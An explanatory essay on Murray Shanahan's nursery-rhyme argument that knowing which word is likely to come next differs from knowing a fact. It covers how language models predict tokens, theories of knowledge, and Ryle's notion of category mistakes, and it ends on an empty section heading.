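# Predicting Words and Knowing Facts: The "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" Argument About Language Models

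## Predicting a word, expressing a proposition, knowing a fact

A language model is a program trained on text to give a probability for each possible next word. It will usually continue "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with "Burundi". Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether this means the program knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda, or only that it has learned which words tend to follow others.

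In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan used "Twinkle, twinkle, little star" to argue that confusing predicting words with knowing facts is a category mistake. To follow his argument, a reader needs to know roughly how language models work, and what philosophers mean by a proposition, knowledge and a category mistake.

### How a language model predicts the next word

Software first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, gives the simple example of "the cat sat on the mat", in which each of the six words is one token. In practice, tokens are often smaller than words. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary at roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens.

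Given any run of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary: how likely that token is to come next. Multiplying these step by step gives the probability of a whole passage:

$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and the upright bar means "given". The network reaches each probability by way of a score. It computes a number $z_v$ for every token $v$, positive or negative, and then converts the scores into probabilities that are all above zero and add up to one:

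$$P(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The scores depend on the network's parameters, which are set during training. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 175 billion of them. In training, the network receives a stretch of real text and assigns probabilities to the next token. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. The penalty is about 0.22 if that probability was 0.8, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats the process with another small batch of text until it has worked through the corpus.

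One way to predict the next word is to count how often each word follows each phrase. But Schüle notes that for ten consecutive words and a vocabulary of 100,000, a full table could need 10<sup>50</sup> entries, far more than any corpus could fill. The table would also give probability zero to any sentence that nobody had written before. A neural network avoids these problems by representing contexts with similar continuations as similar strings of numbers, so what it learns from one phrase carries over to phrases that were never in its training text. A language model is therefore not a lookup table, even though it is trained entirely by predicting text.

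The training penalty compares the network's probabilities only with text, not with the world. High probability therefore means "typical, not correct", as Aboulalaâ writes. A trained network may still contain something that tracks truth, because the penalty determines what training rewards but not what the network comes to contain as a result.

The model outputs a list of probabilities rather than a word. A separate step, called sampling, draws one token from the list, usually at random and weighted by the probabilities. The program adds that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating the process until it draws a token that marks the end.

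In this discussion, "the bare model" means the trained network alone. The chatbots that people use are larger systems built around such a model. Their makers usually add post-training, which is further training after the model has learned to predict text, for instance to give answers that people rate as helpful. Schüle thinks post-training mostly adjusts the output and leaves whatever grasp of meaning the model has unchanged. His evidence is that earlier GPT models showed similar abilities without it, and he acknowledges that other philosophers disagree.

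An example shows what the output looks like. The probabilities here are invented, and for simplicity each word counts as one token.

| Text so far | Likeliest next token | Second | Third | All other tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The country to the south of Rwanda is | Burundi: 0.86 | Tanzania: 0.05 | a: 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Twinkle, twinkle | little: 0.95 | star: 0.02 | twinkle: 0.01 | 0.02 |

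A program that sampled a hundred times from the Rwanda row would produce "Burundi" about 86 times and "Tanzania" about five times. For the rhyme, suppose the model gives "star" a probability of 0.98 once "little" has been added. The continuation "little star" then has a probability of 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93.

Both rows list tokens with numbers that add up to one. Nothing in them marks the Rwanda row as geography or the other as a line from a nursery rhyme. The rows are only the network's output, though, and the computation that produces them could still differ a good deal between the two.

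### Propositions, and words about words

A person who reads the two completed lines does see a difference. Only "The country to the south of Rwanda is Burundi" can be true or false, because "Twinkle, twinkle, little star" addresses a star and asserts nothing about it.

What a declarative sentence asserts is a proposition. The same proposition can turn up in many wordings:

- Burundi is south of Rwanda.
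- Burundi lies to the south of Rwanda.
- Le Burundi est au sud du Rwanda.

The French sentence and the two English ones express the same proposition, so anyone who believes one believes all three. A language model processes them as three different sequences of tokens and computes the probabilities for each from a different context. Experiments are needed to determine whether anything in the network corresponds to the shared proposition.

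One sentence can also express different propositions. Ofra Magidor's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Category Mistakes*, gives the example "I am tall". When Sophie says it, she expresses the proposition that Sophie is tall, but when Jim says it, he expresses a different proposition, which may be false even if hers is true. So a proposition is not the same thing as a string of words, and it is not quite the dictionary meaning of those words either.

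A related distinction is the one between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who writes that Burundi is a country uses the word to talk about a place. Someone who writes that "Burundi" has seven letters mentions the word, and the quotation marks show it. In ordinary life hardly anyone confuses the two. It gets easier to slip when the subject is a machine that handles words, because then both of these are natural things to say:

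- Burundi is south of Rwanda.
- "Burundi" is a likely word after "The country to the south of Rwanda is".

Both sentences express true propositions, but one is about a country and the other is about a word. A person could know either without the other. A child with a map can know the geography without ever having thought about word frequencies. A statistician with frequency tables for a language she can't read might know the fact about the word without knowing that it names a country. One proposition could also be true while the other was false. If most books had repeated an old mapmaker's error, "Tanzania" might be the more likely next word, even though the country south of Rwanda would still be Burundi.

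### What it takes to know that something is so

Knowing-that is knowledge of a proposition, as when someone knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The usual starting point for explaining it is a set of conditions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) states roughly like this. Someone knows a proposition exactly when three conditions hold:

1. the proposition is true;
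2. the person believes it;
3. the belief has proper support or, in the usual term, justification.

Philosophers often present this as the traditional view, though the entry calls that "a bit of a convenient fiction" because it was mostly the view's twentieth-century critics who spelled it out.

Truth is the least disputed condition for knowledge. Nobody can know that eighty-four is prime, because it isn't. Most philosophers, but not all, also accept that knowledge requires outright belief, which is close to having settled the question and is more than thinking something rather likely. In 1966 Colin Radford described a man, Albert, who thinks he knows no English history and is only guessing, but correctly answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603 and gets most of the other questions right too. Radford concluded that Albert had learned the date and still knew it, without believing it. Later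 surveys found that many ordinary speakers react to the story the same way. Some critics reply that Albert tacitly believes the answer, and others that he doesn't know it.

The third condition excludes luck. If William is sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails, and it does, his belief was true but he didn't know. Philosophers have long disputed what must be added to true belief to make it knowledge. On one account, the believer must have access to what supports the belief, such as evidence he could call to mind. Reliabilists hold instead that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer can defend it. A program could meet a demand for reliability much more easily than a demand for evidence open to introspection. But reliabilism as usually stated is a theory about beliefs, so if a program has no beliefs, it can't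 gain knowledge by being accurate.

Even all three conditions together don't seem to be enough for knowledge. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara, writing around 770, imagined thirsty travellers who mistake a mirage for water, but when they reach the spot there happens to be water under a rock. Their belief was true and they had good grounds for it, yet it still seems wrong to say they knew water was there. Edmund Gettier made cases of this kind famous in 1963. Philosophers have since proposed many repairs, but none has won wide acceptance, and some now doubt that knowledge can be broken down into conditions at all.

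There may also be a weaker sense of "know". A teacher who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may only want the number who say "Vienna", whatever their reasons. Some philosophers, including John Hawthorne, take such cases to suggest a lightweight kind of knowledge that requires only true belief. Others treat them as loose talk. Someone who says that a chatbot knows the capital of Austria may well be using the word in this weaker sense, and it would be odd to reply with a theory of justification. But the lightweight sense still requires belief, so it doesn't settle whether programs know things either.

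People also know how to swim, bake a pie or recite a rhyme. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that this knowing-how is a different kind of knowledge from knowing-that, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes his view as the received one among philosophers. Cath (2019), in *Knowing How*, splits it into two claims: that knowing-how isn't any sort of knowing-that, and that it is some sort of ability. Part of Ryle's case was a regress argument. If acting intelligently always required first considering some truth, then considering that truth would itself be an act that one could do intelligently or stupidly. Doing it intelligently would require first considering another truth, and so on without end.

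His opponents, the intellectualists, think that know-how is knowledge of facts. In Pavese's statement of their view in *Skill in Epistemology II*, to know how to do something is to know a true answer to the question of how one could do it oneself.

This older dispute affects which positions people can take on language models. Someone who follows Ryle can deny that a model knows any geography and still credit it with something like know-how, a skill at continuing text. An intellectualist can't take that position so easily, because on her view the skill, if it really is know-how, would already involve knowing a truth.

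### Category mistakes

Ryle also coined the term "category mistake". In *Descartes’ myth*, the opening chapter of *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) explains it with the example of a foreigner visiting Oxford or Cambridge for the first time. His hosts show him colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums and offices, and he then asks where the University is. They have to explain that the University is the way everything he has seen is organised, not another building they left off the tour. The visitor made a category mistake by putting the University in the same class as the Bodleian Library.

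The visitor's trouble is that he hasn't learned to use a word. Ryle was more interested in people who use a word well in everyday life but put it in the wrong category when they theorise. John Doe understands talk about the Average Taxpayer, but if he thinks of the Average Taxpayer as a fellow citizen, he will be puzzled that they never meet in the street. Ryle thought Descartes made this kind of mistake about the mind by treating it as a second thing alongside the body, made of different stuff. For Ryle, one sign of such a mistake is that the terms can't be properly joined in one sentence. For example, a man can buy a left-hand glove and a right-hand glove, but he can't buy a left-hand glove, a right-hand glove and a pair of gloves.

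Later writers mostly apply the term to single sentences, such as "The number two is blue" or "Saturday is in bed". It isn't entirely clear how these relate to the visitor's question, which is an ordinary sentence resting on a misunderstanding. But their oddness is easy to recognise, and it differs from both the plain falsehood of "2 + 2 = 5" and the broken grammar of "The ran this".

Ryle held that category mistakes are meaningless, which was the orthodox view for a while. Quine disagreed and attributed the view to "a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives several reasons to agree with Quine. "John said that the number two is green" is a perfectly acceptable report, which is hard to explain if the words after "that" mean nothing. "The thing I am thinking about is green" is fine if the thing is a pen and bizarre if it is the number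 two, yet the sentence surely has a meaning in both cases. People also use category mistakes as metaphors, as when a critic calls a poem pregnant, and on many theories a metaphor needs a literal meaning.

If such sentences do have a meaning, something else must be wrong with them. Some philosophers say that they fail to express a proposition, others that they express one that is neither true nor false. Magidor has argued instead that they presuppose something their hearers reject. "The number two is green" presupposes that the number two has a colour, much as "George stopped smoking" presupposes that George used to smoke. This would explain why "The number two isn't green" sounds just as bad, since denying a sentence normally preserves its presuppositions. It would also explain why "If numbers have colours, then the number two is green" sounds acceptable, or at least much less strange, because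 the speaker first supposes that numbers have colours. On Magidor's account, a category mistake is a meaningful sentence that is defective in conversation, so a sentence can seem to make no sense and still have a meaning.

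## The argument and the nursery-rhyme test, step by step

Murray Shanahan, a research scientist at Google DeepMind and professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, posted the first version of his paper online on 7 December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He revised it in February 2023. *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, accepted it that September and printed it in February 2024. The passage about Burundi and the nursery rhyme was in the first version and hardly changed. It is only a few sentences long and relies on two earlier parts of the paper, a comparison of three prompts and a story about a woman who asks a man and a machine the same question.

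### Three prompts

A prompt is the text that someone gives a language model to continue. Shanahan considers these:

- "The first person to walk on the Moon was", which a model will probably continue with "Neil Armstrong".
- "Twinkle, twinkle", which it will probably continue with "little star".
- "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to", which it will probably continue with "the Shire".

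The person typing these prompts seems to be asking about space flight, the words of a rhyme and the plot of Tolkien's novels. Shanahan grants that this is true on one level. But he argues that, at the level of the model's operation, the person is always asking the same sort of question: given how words are distributed in a vast body of public text, which words are most likely to come next? "Neil Armstrong", "little star" and "the Shire" are all good answers to that question.

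For a human reader, the answers relate to truth in different ways. The Moon is a real object and Armstrong was a real man, so "Neil Armstrong" is correct because of something that happened. Frodo's return to the Shire is a fact about an imaginary world. Shanahan calls the little star "barely even a fictional object", and the only relevant fact is that the words "little star" occur in a familiar rhyme. These differences matter to anyone who wants to use the output, since, as Shanahan notes, there would be no point in looking for Frodo's descendants in Surrey.

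The rhyme is also unusual because asking how it goes is already asking about words, so the everyday question and the question about likely words are nearly the same. They can still differ. In *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* the Hatter sings "Twinkle, twinkle, little bat", and someone who asks how his version goes doesn't want the most likely word. In the Armstrong example, the everyday question is about a man and the question about likely words is about text, though they happen to have the same answer.

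Shanahan holds that the differences between the Moon, the Shire and the little star don't show up at the level of what the bare model does, which is to generate likely sequences of words. This is right about the task, but the computation inside the network could still differ from one prompt to another. A description can leave out a real difference. For example, a description of a lecture purely as movements of the lips and tongue would not distinguish the part about Armstrong from the part about Frodo, even though the lecturer knew which was which.

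### Alice, Bob and BOT

Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it's Burundi. Because Bob is often wrong about such things, she also asks BOT, an imaginary question-answering program with a language model at its core. BOT gives the same answer. Shanahan thinks Alice could reasonably remark that both of them knew. He then asks whether "know" has the same sense in both cases.

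Bob understands that a person has asked him a question and that his reply will affect what she believes. They have been together for years, so he also has some idea of what she already knows and what she thinks of him. He answers to tell her a fact she wants to know, a purpose that philosophers of language call communicative intent. Bob can also find out whether a sentence is true by going to look, consulting Wikipedia or a book, asking someone who knows the region, thinking it through alone or debating it with friends. According to Shanahan, all of this relies on agreed standards outside Bob by which people can assess what he says.

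BOT produces its answer differently. A bare model only continues text, so it isn't a conversational partner. If BOT's makers gave the model only Alice's question, it might well continue with something other than an answer, because a question followed by its answer in the same passage of prose may be fairly rare in print. It is more common for questions and answers to appear as they do in plays and film scripts, with a speaker's name before each line. So the makers place hidden text before Alice's question. This text introduces a conversation between a user and a clever, knowledgeable AI, and includes two sample questions with answers, one about the sum of two and two and one about where Albert Einstein was born. Alice's question follows as the user's next line, and BOT's name comes after it to mark where the reply should go. The makers hope that the most likely continuation of the whole text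 will say that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

Makers of current chatbots rely much more on post-training than on sample conversations of this kind. Shanahan maintains that his point about likely words still applies after such training.

Shanahan concludes that BOT has no communicative intent. To explain how far we may still talk as if it had a mind, he borrows Daniel Dennett's term "the intentional stance", which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. People take this stance when they say that a phone thinks they are in the car park. Shanahan says the stance justifies Alice's casual remark that BOT knew about Burundi, though he denies that BOT *really* knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He adds that even the stance would not justify saying that BOT knows a person is talking to it.

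He argues for that denial by considering the bare model and the whole system separately, and the nursery rhyme belongs to his argument about the bare model. He writes that the bare model, at bottom, only predicts sequences. Some of those sequences have the form of a proposition, and people care whether they are true, but they have no special status for the model. He then considers a possible reply, that perhaps the model literally knows which words typically follow which others.

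Shanahan grants this but argues that knowing "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" isn't the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He calls confusing the two "a profound category mistake" and uses the rhyme as a comparison. Someone may know that "little" usually follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but the idea of knowing that twinkle twinkle little, he writes, "does not even make sense".

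The passage therefore shows only that "the model knows where Burundi is" does not follow directly from "the model knows which word comes next".

In the first version, the comparison ends with the words "twinkle twinkle little" without quotation marks, just as "Burundi is to the south of Rwanda" appears without them. The magazine version adds quotation marks to "twinkle twinkle little". Taken strictly, this means the sentence mentions the words rather than using them, and the phrase then fails for a trivial reason, which is that a quoted expression on its own can't follow "knowing that". "Knowing that 'Burundi'" fails in the same way. The comparison depends on the words being used, so the unquoted version is the better one to examine.

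### The test in five steps

Let S be any text and W any word, and let SW be the text with the word added to the end. If S is "The country to the south of Rwanda is" and W is "Burundi", then SW is "The country to the south of Rwanda is Burundi". The nursery-rhyme test then goes like this:

1. Suppose that, for every S and W, knowing that W is likely to follow S is the same thing as knowing that SW.
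2. In that case "knowing that SW" must make sense wherever "knowing that W is likely to follow S" makes sense.
3. "Knowing that 'little' is likely to follow 'Twinkle, twinkle'" makes sense. Plenty of three-year-olds know it.
4. "Knowing that twinkle twinkle little" makes no sense.
5. So the supposition in step 1 is false.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts steps 2, 3 and 4 has to accept the conclusion. It starts from an assumption made for the sake of argument, derives a consequence and shows that the consequence is false.

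Step 1 is a claim about every text and every word, so a single exception, such as the rhyme, is enough to refute it. But the rhyme alone doesn't show that the two kinds of knowledge are distinct in the case of Burundi, just as the number 7 refutes the claim that all numbers are even without showing whether 12 is even.

Even if predicting the next word and knowing the fact are different there, it doesn't follow that whoever has one ability lacks the other. Knowing a friend's telephone number isn't the same as knowing her address, but most people who know one know both. A child who can finish the rhyme also knows that stars come out at night. Bob can correctly guess that "Burundi" is the next word in the sentence about Rwanda, and he also knows where the country is. None of the five steps mentions a language model, so they apply equally to Bob and BOT and can't explain why Bob should have the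 geographical knowledge and BOT should not.

Knowing which words follow a phrase can lead someone to a fact about the world, even though the two kinds of knowledge are different. If Alice checked a dozen good encyclopedias and found that "Burundi" followed "The country to the south of Rwanda is" in every one, she would have excellent reason to believe that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

The connection could be even closer. Someone could accept every step about the rhyme and still hold that a model's knowledge of geography consists in an enormous amount of knowledge about words, organised in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a well-known argument in metaphysics that resembles the one about the rhyme. "The statue is Romanesque" can be true, while "The lump of clay is Romanesque" isn't true and is arguably a category mistake, so the argument concludes that the statue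 is something other than the lump. Philosophers dispute this argument, but those who accept it don't deny that the statue is made of clay. The view about geography would need its own defence, but the rhyme gives no reason to reject it in advance.

The five steps lead to the conclusion that a bare model doesn't know where Burundi is only if we also assume that it can't know anything except which words are likely. Shanahan argues for something like this when he says that the model only predicts sequences and that its inner mechanisms can't be sensitive to truth. Those claims support his conclusion, but they need evidence that a nursery rhyme can't provide.

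### Why "knowing that twinkle twinkle little" makes no sense

Step 4 is true, but the phrase fails for reasons that have little to do with prediction. It is incomplete, since it stops before "star". Completing the line doesn't help, because it tells a star to twinkle, and a command can't follow "knows that". "Bob knows that shut the door" is ungrammatical for the same reason.

A sentence about geography can serve as a control. "South" is a likely word after "The country to the", and Bob may well know that. But "Bob knows that the country to the south" makes no sense either, because it breaks off too early. The full sentence is nothing like a rhyme and would state a fact about Africa. If this kind of failure were good evidence about the nature of knowledge, we could get the same evidence by cutting off any line from a geography textbook at the wrong word.

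The failure also differs in kind from a category mistake, which Ryle (1938) called a "type-trespass" in *Categories*, adopting the term "category mistake" only later. He observed that "Saturday is in bed" is absurd even though it breaks no rule of grammar. He chose the word "absurd" over "nonsensical" and "meaningless" partly because people also apply those words to noises like "abracadabra" and to strings of words with no regular grammatical construction. On his account, a type-trespass needs ordinary vocabulary in a well-formed sentence, and "Twinkle twinkle little" isn't a well-formed declarative sentence.

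The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows a simple way to tell ungrammatical strings from category mistakes by putting them in reports of what people say or dream. "John dreamt that the number two is green" contains a category mistake but is acceptable, since people do dream such things. "John dreamt that rides boy the on" is as ungrammatical as the string inside it. "John dreamt that twinkle twinkle little" is also ungrammatical.

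The verb "knows" makes this harder to notice. "John knows that the number two is green" also sounds wrong, because "knows" commits the speaker to the truth of what follows. Category mistakes and grammatical failures therefore both sound wrong with "knows", and are easy to confuse.

Step 2 is also weak because it treats a difference in which phrases make sense as a difference in what those phrases stand for. Making sense is a property of expressions, as Ryle insisted when he wrote that "Nature provides no absurdities". Two expressions can stand for the same thing without fitting into all the same sentences. For example, "Burundi" and "the country to the south of Rwanda" refer to the same place, but "the Republic of Burundi" makes sense and "the Republic of the country to the south of Rwanda" does not. So someone who thinks the two kinds of knowledge are the same can reply that the identity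 holds wherever both phrases make sense, and that one of them doesn't make sense for the rhyme.

### Trying the test on complete sentences

That answer amounts to limiting step 1 to cases where S and W together form a complete declarative sentence. The claim is then that, in those cases, knowing that W is likely to follow S is the same thing as knowing that SW. There is a reason for this restriction: only declarative sentences assert something that can be known. The narrower claim doesn't cover "Twinkle, twinkle, little star", so the rhyme is no longer a counterexample.

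Other examples do count against it. The table below puts them beside the sentences already discussed.

| Text | Likely next word | The result after "Bob knows that" |
|---|---|---|
| Twinkle, twinkle | little | Ungrammatical |
| The country to the | south | Ungrammatical |
| Mary had a little | lamb | Makes sense, though it may be true only in the rhyme |
| Humans use only ten per cent of their | brains | Makes sense, but it's false, so Bob can't know it |
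| The country to the south of Rwanda is | Burundi | Makes sense and is true |

"Mary had a little lamb" is a nursery rhyme and also a complete declarative sentence. Bob can be certain that "lamb" follows "Mary had a little" without having a view on whether a girl called Mary ever owned one. If he thinks the sentence is true only in the rhyme, it is like Frodo's return to the Shire, which is true only in the story. The two kinds of knowledge differ here, even though nothing in the example is nonsense, because one depends on the wording of a text and the other on what somebody owned. This example would have served Shanahan better than "Twinkle, twinkle", even if it is less memorable.

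The sentence about brains is more decisive. People have repeated the ten-per-cent myth so often that "brains" is a very likely next word, and Bob can know that it is. But he can't know that humans use only ten per cent of their brains, because it isn't true. So for some complete declarative sentences, it is possible to know which word is likely to come next but impossible to know that the sentence is true. This argument's only philosophical premise is that knowledge requires truth.

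Someone might narrow the claim again, to complete declarative sentences that are true, but one fact can be worded in many ways. "Burundi" is likely after "The country to the south of Rwanda is", and "le Burundi" is likely after "Le pays au sud du Rwanda est". Suppose that knowing the geographical fact were the same thing as knowing the English word pattern. By the same reasoning, it would also be the same thing as knowing the French one, so knowing the English pattern would be the same thing as knowing the French pattern. It isn't, because Alice, who knows no French, knows the English pattern and has never come across the French one.

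Knowing the fact also can't be the same as knowing all such patterns, in every language and phrasing, because people who know where Burundi is know at most a tiny share of them.

Shanahan is right that knowing which word is likely isn't the same as knowing the corresponding fact, because likely words can form a false statement and the same fact can be worded in many ways. The oddity of "knowing that twinkle twinkle little" adds almost nothing to these reasons. It is also hard to find anyone who would say the two kinds of knowledge are the same. People who credit language models with knowledge usually make a different claim, that a model has learned facts *in the course of* learning to predict words.

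The rhyme does show that getting the next word right doesn't by itself prove that a program knows any fact beyond the text. A program can continue "Twinkle, twinkle" perfectly even though there is no fact about the world behind the words, and it may have got to "Burundi" in the same way.

Teachers face a version of this problem. A child who chants "seven eights are fifty-six" may be doing arithmetic or may just be reciting, as she does with the nursery rhyme, and the chant sounds the same either way. The teacher can find out more by asking how many chairs there are in seven rows of eight. One can ask similar questions about Burundi, such as what lies north of it or which border a traveller would cross on the way south out of Rwanda. There is no such question for the little star, because there is no fact to ask about in a different way. The usual way of telling rote from knowledge therefore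 can't be applied to Shanahan's example, which limits how much we can learn from it about cases where it can.

### Two things called a category mistake

Shanahan treats the confusion between knowing about words and knowing about countries as a category mistake. He then says that it at least makes sense to think of the whole system, of which the bare model is a part, as having beliefs: "There is no category error here." He still thinks that BOT has no beliefs, but he considers the question sensible. The contrast implies that the question isn't sensible for the bare model, and that ascribing beliefs to it treats it as a kind of thing it is not.

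These are separate charges. One concerns what is known, and the other concerns who or what does the knowing.

#### Confusing words with countries

Ryle offered a test for whether two things belong to different categories. It uses a frame, which is a sentence with a part removed, such as "... is in bed". Two things belong to different categories if some frame becomes a sensible sentence with one of them and an absurd sentence with the other. "Gilbert Ryle is in bed" is sensible and "Saturday is in bed" is absurd, so a man and a day of the week belong to different categories.

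The country Burundi and the word "Burundi" also differ on this test. A country can have an army, but it is absurd to suppose that a word has one. Moving from thinking about the word to thinking about the country without noticing could fairly be called a category mistake in Ryle's sense.

But Shanahan's charge is about two pieces of knowledge, knowledge *that* "Burundi" is likely to come next and knowledge *that* Burundi is south of Rwanda. Both are knowing-that, because what Bob knows in each case is a proposition. He can know, doubt, forget or be told either one, and either can be true. Mistaking one for the other might be serious, but it wouldn't be absurd. Someone who did so would be wrong about which fact she knew, like someone who has a friend's telephone number and thinks she can therefore find the house.

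This isn't quite conclusive, because Ryle warned against assuming that things which fit the same frame must share a category. His example was "I" and "the writer of this paper". They are interchangeable in many sentences, but only "I" can go into "... never wrote a paper" without absurdity. So some frame that nobody has thought of yet might separate the two pieces of knowledge. The example also raises a doubt about the test. If a man and a description of him can belong to different types, the test may find differences of category almost everywhere, and then finding one here would show little. Ryle ends his paper by asking what the tests of absurdity are, and he doesn't answer the question there.

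A plainer term than "category mistake" would make Shanahan's argument less persuasive, even if the term is just a vivid name for a bad confusion. Calling something a category mistake suggests that no evidence could make it right, just as no discovery could show that Saturday is in bed. The difference between knowing one fact and knowing another doesn't have this consequence, because evidence can show that someone who knows one also knows the other.

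#### Ascribing knowledge to the wrong kind of thing

The charge about the knower is much closer to what Ryle had in mind. The sentence "... knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda" makes sense with "Bob" in the gap and is absurd with "Saturday". The dispute is over whether it makes sense or is absurd with "the bare model".

The nursery-rhyme test can't settle this, because it holds the knower fixed and varies only what is known. How the claim sounds doesn't settle it either. Engineers and users often say that a model knows things, and this doesn't sound absurd to them the way "Saturday knows things" would. Ryle allowed for cases like this. He thought some category violations are so blatant that people produce them only on purpose, while others are "insidious", and a seemingly valid argument can lead a careful person into them. One of his examples is "I am now lying", which sounds like an ordinary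 remark until one tries to work out whether it is true and runs into a contradiction.

If "The bare model knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda" is a category mistake, it must be an insidious one, so one would like to see the contradiction it leads to. Shanahan doesn't derive one. He gives the reader the nursery rhyme instead, where the nonsense is easy to hear, but that nonsense is a failure of grammar.

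Even if the sentence did sound odd, the oddness might only reflect the listener's assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "The priest is pregnant" sounds odd to speakers who assume that all priests are men, but unremarkable to speakers who assume that there are women priests too. If talk of models knowing things works the same way, people who assume that only living creatures have knowledge will find it odd, and people without that assumption will just ask whether it is true. The oddness then couldn't serve as an independent reason to believe that only living creatures have knowledge.

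The charge about words and countries is also hard to reconcile with the charge about the knower. If a bare model literally knows that "Burundi" is a likely next word, then it is the kind of thing that can know a proposition. Saying that it also knows where Burundi is may then be false, but it can't be a category mistake about the knower. If a bare model isn't the kind of thing that can know anything, then it doesn't know which words are likely either, and nobody can be confusing two pieces of knowledge it has.

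Shanahan doesn't contradict himself here, because he grants only for the sake of argument that a bare model knows word patterns. His considered view is that it doesn't really know anything. He is therefore using the rhyme to answer a concession he doesn't accept, and his own case depends on his account of what kind of thing a bare model is.

Ryle's original example can be used against the sceptic. The visitor to Oxford had seen the colleges, libraries and offices, and his mistake was to ask for the University as something further. Suppose a system gave the right answer about Burundi in every wording and language, used it to plan a route, noticed when a map had swapped Burundi and Rwanda, and changed its answer when it had good reason to. Someone who accepted all this and then asked whether the system *also* knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda might be making the same mistake. Shanahan could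 reply that a bare model does none of these things by itself, since it only produces probabilities for the next word, and that a larger system has to do the rest.

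## Shanahan's own position: caution about the word "know"

Shanahan advises looking at how these systems work before describing them in words that people normally use for one another. He says he isn't arguing that a system built on a language model could never have beliefs, and he doesn't defend any theory of what belief is, so his position is less harsh than the phrase "profound category mistake" makes it sound. In a footnote, he explains that asking whether something "really" knows means asking whether we would still want to use the word "know" after learning more about it.

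### Watches and chatbots

Dennett's intentional stance helps to explain why people use the word "know" so freely. Someone playing against a chess program can't follow its calculations, but she can ask what a sensible player who wanted to win would do in its position. If its queen is under attack, she can expect it to move the queen. Such predictions usually work, and she can make them without any opinion about what happens inside the program. Dennett concluded that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way, across many situations, is a believer in the full sense. Shanahan concludes only that the stance permits a convenient way of speaking, which the speaker may not want to defend if pressed.

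Shanahan's everyday examples include saying that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, or that a mail server won't talk to the network. He thinks such remarks are harmless because nobody takes them seriously enough to ask the watch to do better next time. People do ask chatbots to do better, and sometimes it works. Shanahan mentions that language models solve more reasoning problems when the prompt tells them to "think step by step". So we can't dismiss such remarks about chatbots as shorthand on the grounds that nobody would act on them.

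The shorthand can then mislead people. In the magazine version, Shanahan warns that users and developers may expect a system to match people on tasks where it can't. If Bob knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda, Alice can assume he also knows that Rwanda is north of Burundi, but she would have to check whether the same is true of BOT. Shanahan also worries about how researchers talk to journalists and policy makers. In a technical paper, "belief" may stand for a precisely defined mechanism, but people outside the field will probably take the word in its ordinary sense.

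### Storing knowledge and having it

Shanahan does not object to saying that a bare model "encodes", "stores" or "contains" knowledge. An encyclopedia does that too, and he accepts that a model may encode kinds of everyday knowledge that no encyclopedia captures. But he thinks that saying a bare model "knows" something is a figure of speech, just as it would be to say that Wikipedia "knew" Burundi was south of Rwanda.

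The comparison shows that something can contain knowledge without knowing anything. But a model differs from an encyclopedia in at least one big way. An encyclopedia only stores sentences that people wrote, like the one about Burundi, while a model can answer questions worded in ways nobody has used before, rather than just looking up stored answers. If an encyclopedia could do that, people might be less sure that "Wikipedia knew" was only a figure of speech.

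Shanahan denies beliefs to a bare model mainly because it has no access to anything outside itself against which to measure its words, and no other external standard to apply, such as agreement with other speakers. He thinks such standards only make sense for a whole system, so he sees no category error in asking whether a chatbot has beliefs, even though his answer for BOT is "surely still 'no'". BOT can't use the words "true" and "false" in all the ways that people do, so it can't fully take part in what he calls "the human language game of truth". "Language game" is Ludwig Wittgenstein's term for a use of words together with the activity it belongs to, such as giving orders or reporting a measurement. For truth, the activity includes the checking and arguing that Bob can do, and conceding when one turns out to be wrong.

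### The clarifications of 2024

Some readers took the paper to mean that chatbots are nothing more than next-word predictors and therefore can't have beliefs. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, rejected that reading and said he wished he had expressed himself more carefully. His main example was his statement that a bare model doesn't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. He also regretted writing that many tasks requiring intelligence in people can be "reduced to" next-token prediction. He said "cast as" would have been better, because "reduced to" seems to rule out calling a model intelligent.

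He explained that the paper is part of a larger project in the spirit of Wittgenstein's later work. He dislikes metaphysical claims about what something *is*, and prefers to ask how people use a word, or how they should. For belief, this means looking at when people say that somebody believes something, what they expect to follow from it, and what makes them withdraw the claim, rather than starting with a definition and searching BOT for whatever fits it.

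On this approach, "LLMs do not literally have beliefs" is shorthand. Shanahan's fuller version is roughly that it isn't always appropriate to use the word "belief" about what a language model says, even when it would be if a person said the same thing.

That is a much weaker claim than most readers would have understood the original sentence to make. Someone who thinks that chatbots know a great deal could accept it, because "not always" is compatible with "often". Some of the first paper is also hard to read this way. His statement that a bare model's inner mechanisms can't be sensitive to truth looks like a claim about how the model works, and experiments could count against it regardless of how we use the word "belief".

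### From the bare model to the robot

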